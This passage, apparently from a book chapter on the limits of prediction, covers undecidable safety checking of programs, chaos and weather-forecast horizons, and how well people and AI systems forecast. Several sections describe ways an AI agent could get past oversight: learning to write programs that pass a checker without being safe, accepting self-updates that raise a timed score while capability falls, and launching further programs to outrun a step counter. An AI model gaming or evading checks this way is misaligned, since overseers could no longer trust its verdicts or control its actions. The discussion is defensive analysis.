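Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read the code of every program and always give the right answer within a second. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own text with a limit of *T* steps. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe, which is the unsafe action. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program stops and does nothing. Either verdict is wrong if it arrives before the limit. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor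 for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program is short even when *T* is large, because only the written-out number *T* gets longer.

This largely answers the objection that nothing about real computers is undecidable because they are finite. The objection is correct in principle. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so if it runs for that many steps without opening the safe, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But a program with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10<sup>30</sup> states, which would take 40 trillion years to go through at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle's argument shows that an always-correct checker must do work on that scale for some of these programs. Such a checker also needs at least about as much memory as the programs it judges. As Melo and colleagues point out, checking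 the checker would then require a still larger machine, and so on without end.

For a finite machine, the problem is thus decidable but intractable, like many of the planning problems in the previous section. A short time limit helps more, because if a script may run for only a tenth of a second, a complete rehearsal also takes about a tenth of a second. But the checker has to give the script the same inputs it will get in the street, and may not know what those will be.

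### Random programs and hostile ones

These proofs are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a simple test would be wrong. Pérez-Acle measured this with 2.2 million random programs for a very simple computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened.

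An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. Violations usually came early, with the median first violation between steps 2 and 6 at every program length.

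However long the confidentiality test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret. Every wrongly rejected program that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

The safety figures are encouraging, but they don't apply directly to the scripts that people and agents write. A maintenance script may do nothing for weeks and then act on the first of the month. Random strings of instructions rarely contain such a delay. Pérez-Acle also notes that a different mix of programs would give different rates. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

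Most of the checkers Pérez-Acle tested failed on programs designed to defeat them. Each of the eight checkers was given a program written to do the opposite of its verdict, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Seven were wrong every time, and only the checker that ran the program for the whole limit was always right. The seven included one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden command. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

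How reassuring this is depends on who writes the programs. An attacker has an obvious reason to write one that gets past the checker. An AI agent might learn to do the same without intending to, if its training or its own trial and error favours programs that pass. Moser and colleagues warn that once the proposer can anticipate the check, it may optimise for passing the check instead of for real improvement.

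Moser and colleagues show that keeping the checker secret or making it random does not restore a full guarantee. If a checker that flips coins were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, another program could simulate all the possible coin flips, take the majority verdict, and be right every time, which is impossible. Secrecy may still be worth having against a particular attacker, because it makes it harder to construct a program that the checker gets wrong. But such a program still exists, and each verdict reveals a little more about how the checker works.

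### Agents that change their own code

An agent that changes itself is harder to check because each approval applies to a version the agent may soon replace. Moser and colleagues study a check that accepts an update only if it is a real improvement. In general, no automatic check can accept every improvement and nothing else because, as before, someone can write an update that is good if the check rejects it and bad if the check accepts it. Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for the score the agent achieves within the limit.

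That score can go up while the agent gets worse. Suppose a program handles ten test situations correctly but slowly, so that a test with a one-second limit gives it zero. The first update makes it handle one situation quickly but fail another, and four more updates do the same. The check accepts every update because the timed score rises, from 0 to 5 in all, but the number of situations the program can handle falls from 10 to 5. At the kerb, a correct answer that comes too late may be useless, so the timed score may be the right one to use. But a fleet agent that plans routes overnight can use slow answers, so these updates would halve what it can do. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a longer limit from time to time, which would reveal the loss.

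*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) reaches a much stronger conclusion. It argues that a system's safety can be certified to last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system would no longer be general.

The theorem behind this claim is sound. If a rule that turns each program into its next version makes some safe programs unsafe, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, since keeping the same safety status after the update is a non-trivial property of what a program does.

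The conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because we can still prove things about one program, or about an endless series of versions, without a method that works for every program. Suppose the fleet agent rewrites its route planner every night, for ever, but every speed command passes through a fixed routine that the agent cannot alter and that limits speed to four kilometres an hour. A proof of a few lines shows that no version will ever command a higher speed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. In this case the loss is small. The proof covers only speed, however, and a bad route can still hurt someone at four kilometres an hour.

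Gumbau Mezquita also argues that limiting agents to finite machines doesn't avoid the problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can always decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure, however large. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that nobody can certify an agent across all possible finite hardware, but concedes that certifying one fixed, finite system is decidable. A company with one model of robot needs only the certificate for that model. Computing it may take too long, but this is the same problem as the 40 trillion years discussed earlier. Gumbau Mezquita has since given the paper a narrower title, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

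The limits are less strict for a statistical check, which is allowed some chance of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two requirements for such a check over a long series of updates. Its chances of accepting a dangerous update must add up to a finite total, and it must never stop accepting good updates. A check with a constant 1% chance of accepting each dangerous update has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2% however many updates follow. The paper proves that a check can meet both requirements in some settings but not in others, so the designers of a self-changing agent have to find out which kind of setting theirs is.

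### Choosing programs that a checker can clear

The undecidability results concern an arbitrary program from an unknown source, and nobody has to accept such programs. Melo and colleagues argue that designers should start from parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. This can produce infinitely many different systems, all of them proved safe.

An ordinary neural network always finishes running, since it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. Even a greyscale image of eight by eight pixels has about 10<sup>154</sup> possible versions, which is too many to try, so Melo and colleagues prefer to check each output as it appears. A separate function tests the output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a harmless default.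 The speed routine in the fleet example does this for one number, and a later section returns to such runtime shields. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a function that can recognise a harmful output.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and it always finishes if the software stops it after a fixed number of pieces. But an agent typically runs the model repeatedly, feeding in the results of its earlier actions, and nothing in the model forces that outer loop to end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that puts the whole system in a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit to be small enough to make checking feasible, and mention 2<sup>80</sup> steps. That still seems far too many, because a million machines each doing a billion steps a second would need 38 years to run them.

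The counter also has to include every program the agent starts. Otherwise, an agent could launch a second program just before reaching its limit, and that program could launch a third. Stopping isn't always safe, either. A robot whose counter runs out halfway across a road stops in front of traffic, so the final state has to be safe to stay in. Melo and colleagues note more generally that a system whose safety can be decided may turn out to be unsafe.

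Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricted programs. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for narrow purposes such as train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within such restrictions. This may be true of the machine's research, but research is mostly calculation, and a calculation isolated from the outside world harms nobody until someone acts on the result. The agent could use any program for research and a much simpler language for commands that move robots, send money or change other people's files. People could still cause harm by acting on the agent's bad advice, but the agent's direct actions would be far easier to check.

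### Refusing what the checker cannot clear

None of the theorems prevents a checker from being safe. A checker that rejects every program never lets a harmful one through, but it is useless. A cautious checker's usefulness depends on how many safe programs it must reject.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no checker can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". A checker is *accurate* if every answer it does give is correct, and *trusted* by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It is *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

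The simplest form of the proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program loops forever if the checker answers "always finishes", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate checker can't give that answer, because giving it would make it false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and be certain that the program finishes, but the checker has to answer "don't know". The same result holds for whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that the checker always finishes and never enters such a state itself. It also holds if the checker instead gives probabilities that may be off by up to 25 percentage points.

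This defect in AI is less serious than it sounds, because a system falls short of the paper's definition of human-level if it misses a single problem that a human can solve. The comparison may also favor humans unfairly, because their proof assumes that the checker is accurate. A person would be in the checker's position if a program asked for their prediction and then did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results are worst-case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The checker will refuse some harmless programs, including a few that its users know to be harmless, but the consequence for safety is mild.

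To decide which refusals are acceptable, Pérez-Acle divides the safe programs into those the checker must admit and those it may admit or refuse. The checker then needs an *admission list* that contains all the required programs, no unsafe ones, and any selection of the optional ones. A checker that meets these requirements and always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when at least one such list is decidable. If the checker may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, it only needs to be able to confirm each program on the list eventually.

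For the delivery company, the obligatory programs might be those that stop a robot, lower its speed limit or send it home by a stored route. The company could require these scripts to be plain sequences of approved commands, without loops, and test the commands thoroughly in advance, including how they interact. The checker would then admit scripts by their form, without having to predict what an arbitrary program will do. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check because form is a property of a program's text, not its behavior.

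The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Proof-carrying code requires every program to come with a safety proof that the checker can verify quickly. The program's author must find that proof, so the checker still rejects a harmless program if its author can't find one.

The share of safe programs that a checker refuses varies a great deal. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and methods that were never wrong cleared 98.2% of them as safe. A cruder list admitted only programs with no forbidden operation anywhere in them. On small finite models of programs, it admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Larger programs will probably need more sophisticated lists.

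The method fails if the designers require the checker to admit too many programs. If it must admit every safe program, the list has to be the complete set of safe programs, which no checker can confirm. The company therefore has to choose in advance what its robots must be able to do, and it may choose badly. Suppose an underpass begins to flood and the agent writes an unusual script to bring the robots out with medicines for people nearby. The checker may refuse the script because it has the wrong form, and people would then come to harm through inaction.

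## How quickly forecasts of physical systems fail

A checker can read a script's input exactly, but a robot has to measure its surroundings, and every measurement is slightly wrong. In some physical systems these errors stay small, but in others they grow until the forecast is worthless, even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion perfectly and has unlimited computing power. This *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* is the defining feature of chaos.

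Even a simple calculation can make a small error grow quickly. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats. Starting from 0.2001, it runs 0.4002, 0.8004, 0.6008, 0.2016, which is still close to the first sequence. But the gap doubles at every step, and by the twelfth step the two numbers are 0.2 and 0.6096. If the gap had started at a billionth, it would have taken about 29 steps to grow that large. Making the starting number 100,000 times more accurate therefore delays the error by only about 17 steps.

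The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose the first measurement is wrong by *δ* and errors double every *d* days. After *t* days the error is *δ* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. If the largest error the forecaster can tolerate is *Δ*, the forecast stays useful until *δ* × 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> = *Δ*, which rearranges to

*T* ≈ *d* · log<sub>2</sub>(*Δ*/*δ*)

*T* is the number of doublings it takes for the starting error to reach the tolerable error, *Δ*, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. If *Δ* is the typical gap between two states picked at random, *T* is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The formula is approximate because real errors don't grow at a steady rate, and their growth slows as they approach their maximum size.

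If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the initial state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Forecasting 60 days further ahead would require instruments about a billion times more accurate.

Weather is the best-measured case, largely because of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose 1963 model of chaos had three equations. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere must be unstable because the weather doesn't repeat itself. If small differences stayed small, then whenever the weather came back close to an earlier state, it would follow nearly the same course as before and end up repeating itself. Lorenz (1982) wrote that the lack of repetition is sufficient evidence of instability but doesn't show how soon the errors become large. To find that out, meteorologists run a model from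 two slightly different starting states and measure how fast the runs separate.

Estimates of how quickly weather forecast errors double vary widely. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early model errors doubled every five days. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), Lorenz later estimated a doubling time of about three days for errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems. In two recent AI weather models, errors double in about one day. Over two weeks, an error grows only sevenfold if it doubles every five days but about 16,000-fold if it doubles daily, so forecasting two weeks ahead at the faster rate would require a far more accurate starting state.

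### When better measurement stops helping

Under the formula, good enough instruments could extend a forecast by any number of days, though each extra day is harder to gain than the last. In 1969 Lorenz proposed, more pessimistically, that some fluid systems have a horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, calls this the real butterfly effect, because it is what Lorenz had in mind when he asked in 1972 whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

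A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain small eddies. Forecast errors double faster for the clouds than for the whole system, and faster still for the eddies. Because motions at different scales affect each other, errors in the eddies eventually spread to the clouds and then to the whole system. Better measurement removes the large-scale, slow-growing errors but leaves the small-scale, fast-growing ones.

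Palmer works through an example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the observations are perfect and the forecasts are good for seven days. Someone then buys a bigger computer and halves the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, the improvement adds three and a half days, not seven. The next halving adds half of that, and so on:

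(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 2 × 7 = 14 days

The sum in brackets never passes 2, because each term covers half the remaining distance to 2. The table compares this with a system in which every halving adds three and a half days.

| Halvings | Box width | Horizon if every halving adds 3.5 days | Horizon if each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 5 km | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
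| 2 | 2.5 km | 14 days | 12.25 days |
| 5 | about 300 m | 24.5 days | 13.8 days |
| 10 | about 10 m | 42 days | 13.99 days |

Halving the width of the boxes ten times would require about a million times as many boxes to cover the globe in a single layer. All further halvings combined would add ten minutes to the forecast's range.

Palmer argues that this limit is consistent with deterministic equations because only a forecast with exactly zero error could run forever. Any error, however small, makes the forecast fail within two weeks.

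No one has proved that the real equations of fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, behave this way. In 2024, Palmer linked the question to an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem about whether solutions to those equations always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since answered that problem with a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. The proof involves a smooth force driving a fluid that starts at rest. Lorenz's claim remains open because it is about how fast two nearly identical flows drift apart.

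According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own calculation is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising a distribution of energy across scales that Palmer associates with three-dimensional turbulence. The distribution matters because the finite limit on prediction disappears if the small eddies hold little enough of the energy. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, critics of Palmer's article conclude that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado at all, because friction between molecules damps out so small a disturbance.

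Tiny disturbances, such as the flap of a butterfly's wings, may matter little to weather forecasts in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest errors in the starting conditions were at the largest scales. If that is typical, many forecasts fail because of errors in the broad weather pattern, which better observations could still reduce.

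### The dispute over two weeks

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit directly. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the global weather six hours ahead, and it forecasts further by using its own output as the next input. They ran it from 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020. For each one, they began with the standard reconstruction of the world's weather at that moment. They ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times.

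Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average and at least 77% less in every case, so the typical error fell by a little over 60%. For 61 of the dates, they matched the weather out to 32 days. A 15-day forecast from the adjusted starting conditions was about as accurate as an ordinary five-day one. The forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in weather measurements.

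Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is predicting as an input. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. Hindsight helps just as much in the doubling example. Someone who notes whether the number was above or below one half at each of 30 steps can work out the starting number to within about a billionth, and then reproduce most of the sequence accurately. The sequence is still chaotic, and the observer couldn't have predicted it from an ordinary measurement at the start.

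Vonich and Hakim also argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting conditions should give a useful forecast a month ahead, so perhaps the small scales affect the large ones only weakly. But their method can adjust roughly ten million numbers for each forecast, and some of the adjustments may be compensating for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the record of the atmosphere. To check, they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but Vonich and Hakim accept that their method corrects a mixture of measurement error and model error.

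AI weather models also seem to lack the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Selz and Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The tiny errors grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four newer models that produce a range of possible futures also reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. This result comes from only one starting date.

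Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for both the missing effect and the good forecasts. The data used to train these models leave out most small, fast processes. To see what difference this makes, they used a simple artificial system with eight slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Because they had the system's exact equations, they knew it had the butterfly effect.

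A neural network trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. A second network, trained on only the slow variables at intervals ten times longer, showed no butterfly effect and forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that such a network learns how the fast variables affect the slow ones on average. It doesn't have to track the fast variables, so errors in them don't enter the forecast.

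They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version shows something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop probably comes from the one-hour version's own errors, which accumulate over the 24 steps it takes to cover each day. Finer detail doesn't always reduce accuracy. DeepMind's newest model, WeatherNext 3, produces hourly output on a finer grid and set a new record for forecasts of this range.

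The artificial system weakens Vonich and Hakim's bolder conclusion. Its fast variables control how quickly errors grow in the slow ones, yet a network trained without the fast variables still forecasts well and doesn't reproduce this effect. GraphCast's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about how strongly small scales affect large ones in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that an AI model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. The exact limit of weather prediction is still disputed. Studies that Vonich and Hakim cite put it at around 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. But nobody yet has a way to find in advance the starting conditions that produced their month-long forecasts.

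### Progress inside the limit

Forecasts are still improving. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about a decade. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run it 1,000 times for each storm.

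It has also done well in real time. Up to September 6, 2026, its five-day storm track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). In October it correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). These are large gains in safety, because an extra day of warning gives people another day to evacuate. They don't conflict with Lorenz's limit, because they are for forecasts three to five days ahead, well short of two weeks.

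A storm's strength has been harder to predict than its path. Large air currents steer a cyclone, but small-scale processes around its centre determine how strong it gets. DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts on path but only matched them on strength. The European weather centre's AI model predicted paths well in 2025 but, according to Lowry, predicted strength less accurately than a simple historical average. The weather centre has since introduced a correction that cut strength errors to a third of their previous size in tests on that year's storms. Such failures can be deadly. In 2023, physics-based models failed to predict Hurricane Otis's sudden growth from a tropical storm to the highest hurricane category, and it killed dozens of people on Mexico's Pacific coast (Lapointe, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*).

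Running a model 1,000 times instead of 50 makes it much less likely to miss a rare event like this, provided the model gives the event roughly the right probability. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, warn that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which by definition aren't in the training data. A robot that has learned from ordinary streets has the same weakness, and running its model more times won't fix it.

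### What a robot can still predict

Physical systems differ in how far ahead they can be predicted. Errors in the positions of the inner planets take millions of years to double, while errors in a small eddy of air double almost at once. In some systems errors shrink, so a robot watching a ball roll into a gutter can be quite wrong about its speed and direction and still be right about where it ends up.

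The horizon also depends on how precise a prediction the agent needs. Suppose a ball is bouncing over cobbles towards the road. The robot's camera locates it to within a centimetre, the error doubles with each bounce, and there are two bounces a second. If the robot needs to know the ball's position to within half a metre, the formula gives log<sub>2</sub>50, or 5.6 bounces, which is 2.8 seconds. A camera ten times better would add 1.7 seconds. If the robot only needs to know whether the ball will be somewhere in the road, and can therefore tolerate an error of four metres, the horizon with the original camera is 4.3 seconds, a gain of 1.5 seconds without new hardware.

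The robot can also take new measurements, each of which brings the error back down to a centimetre. It therefore only has to predict far enough ahead to react and stop, rather than predict the whole path.

Even for one system, the horizon changes from moment to moment. Palmer notes that the weather is sometimes predictable for more than two weeks and sometimes for less. Forecasters judge how far ahead they can predict by running a model, typically 50 times, from slightly different starting states. If the runs stay close together, forecasters can trust the forecast further ahead. A robot could do the same with its world model and stop relying on a prediction once the runs spread apart.

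If a robot's learned world model has the same defect as the AI weather models, runs that start from almost identical states will stay close together for too long, and the robot will be overconfident. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that with larger starting differences, runs of AI and physics-based models spread apart in much the same way. The robot should therefore vary its starting states by at least as much as its sensors err.

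Averages can still be predictable when details no longer are. In the doubling example, an ordinary measurement of the starting number is not precise enough to predict the hundredth number, but for nearly every starting number the long-run average is one half. The European weather centre, ECMWF, can predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. *Living with the butterfly effect* reports that the forecast horizon extends beyond two weeks as forecasts cover larger areas and longer periods. Climate projections estimate how the statistics of the weather will change over decades, without predicting the weather on any particular day.

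The delivery robot might similarly know that its wheels slip on one turn in 200 at a certain corner in November, but not whether they will slip on the next one. That is enough to set a lower speed for the corner, but not to choose a safe moment to turn.

Such averages stay accurate only while the conditions that produced them last. Beucler and colleagues point out that climate models have to predict responses to conditions nobody has observed, such as much higher levels of greenhouse gases, and that learning these responses from past observations alone seems infeasible. An agent can cause the same problem on a small scale by changing the conditions itself. If the company sends forty robots a day round a corner that used to see two, their wheels will pack the wet leaves into a slick layer, and the old figure of one slip in 200 will be too low.

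## Predicting people and predicting oneself

A delivery robot's most important forecasts are about people, but nobody has equations of motion for human behavior. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition, tested how well researchers could predict what would happen to particular families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the competition's design and results.

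The organisers used a long-running study of American families who had a child around 2000. They supplied 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and the age of nine. Competitors had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The score compared their errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

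*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Of 160 teams, many using machine learning, the best scored about 0.2 on grades and on material hardship, and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple statistical model did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many teams. It used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) when the child was nine.

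The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the teams tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, the large errors were on the families who were evicted. This pattern should worry a robot's designers, because a forecaster can be right about nearly everybody by always predicting that nothing bad will happen.

To find out why the errors persisted, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. They also split the average squared error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. If *X* is a person's record,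 *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the prediction, then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))<sup>2</sup>] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])<sup>2</sup>]

where E means an average over people and Var(*Y* | *X*) is the variance among people with the same record. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

Much of what the families described was missing from the records. After the age-nine survey, the father of a girl the researchers call Bella died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, and Bella then began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles was predicted to average 3.15 on a four-point scale but averaged 1.75 in a term when he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Lola did better than the model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which the survey didn't ask about.

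A longer survey would catch more of these details, but it would also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived, and the teams could learn from the grades of only 2,121 children.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling prediction error "irreducible", because it is irreducible only for a given set of information, and nobody can tell how much would remain if someone measured everything relevant. They add that some newer methods that use administrative records or children's own essays are beginning to predict accurately. Accuracy also depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when, and how they will vote at the next election than at the one two elections later.

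By that reasoning, whether a child at the kerb is predictable depends on the camera and its distance from the child. The robot's task is also easier in one respect, because far less can happen to change the outcome in two seconds than in six years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The test generates its *dataset questions* automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. It takes its *market questions* from prediction markets and similar platforms, and these often concern one-off events.

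In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Around April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on market questions. A forecaster would get those scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of about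 80% and 76%, respectively. Good Judgment is a superforecasting company, so it has an interest in the comparison.

There are two reasons for caution about the July result. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Forecasters also see the current market price when they answer a market question, and can do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had scored worse than the price, and that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had reliably beaten it.

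The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and bots the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
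| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus tournament open to everyone, a bot was in first place on August 20 and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

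A forecaster who matches the best people can still be badly wrong, as the best people sometimes are. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI then solved one.

Most of the questions in these tests are also about what will happen, but an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen *if* it took each one. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

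Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an agent. Suppose the delivery company's records show that when a robot set off across a side road, the approaching driver slowed down 99 times out of 100. If those robots set off only when the driver was already braking, the figure is almost no evidence of what drivers do when a robot pulls out in front of them. The robot needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen if it set off with what would happen if it waited in the same situation. Nobody can rerun the same moment on a real street to check such a forecast, so the institute is testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

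### Predictions that change what they predict

Drivers also watch the robot and try to predict it. If the robot edges forward, an approaching driver may brake, and if it waits, the driver may carry on. Whether the driver will brake therefore depends on a choice the robot has not yet made. If drivers learn over time that the robots always give way, they may stop slowing down for them. A forecast based on last year's drivers would then be wrong because of how the robots behaved.

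A published forecast can become wrong because people respond to it. Suppose an app tells commuters what share of them will drive over a bridge tomorrow. With no forecast, 90% would drive, but the more traffic the app predicts, the more people take the train. If the published share is *p*, the share who drive is 0.9 − 0.6*p*. Publishing 90% brings the true figure down to 36%. Publishing 36% the next day raises it to about 68%.

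The app can still get it right by solving *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives 56.25%. If it publishes that figure, that share will drive. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that there is always an election forecast that stays correct after it is published, provided that the voters' response has no sudden jumps. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also argues that a prediction can allow for the effect of somebody learning it, since engineers already build control systems that do this.

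A self-consistent forecast can be accurate and still do harm. If a trusted source announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, even though an announcement that the bank was sound would also have proved accurate. If a robot predicts that a child will run into the road and sounds its horn, it may startle the child into doing so, and a designer who scored the robot only on accuracy would count this as a success.

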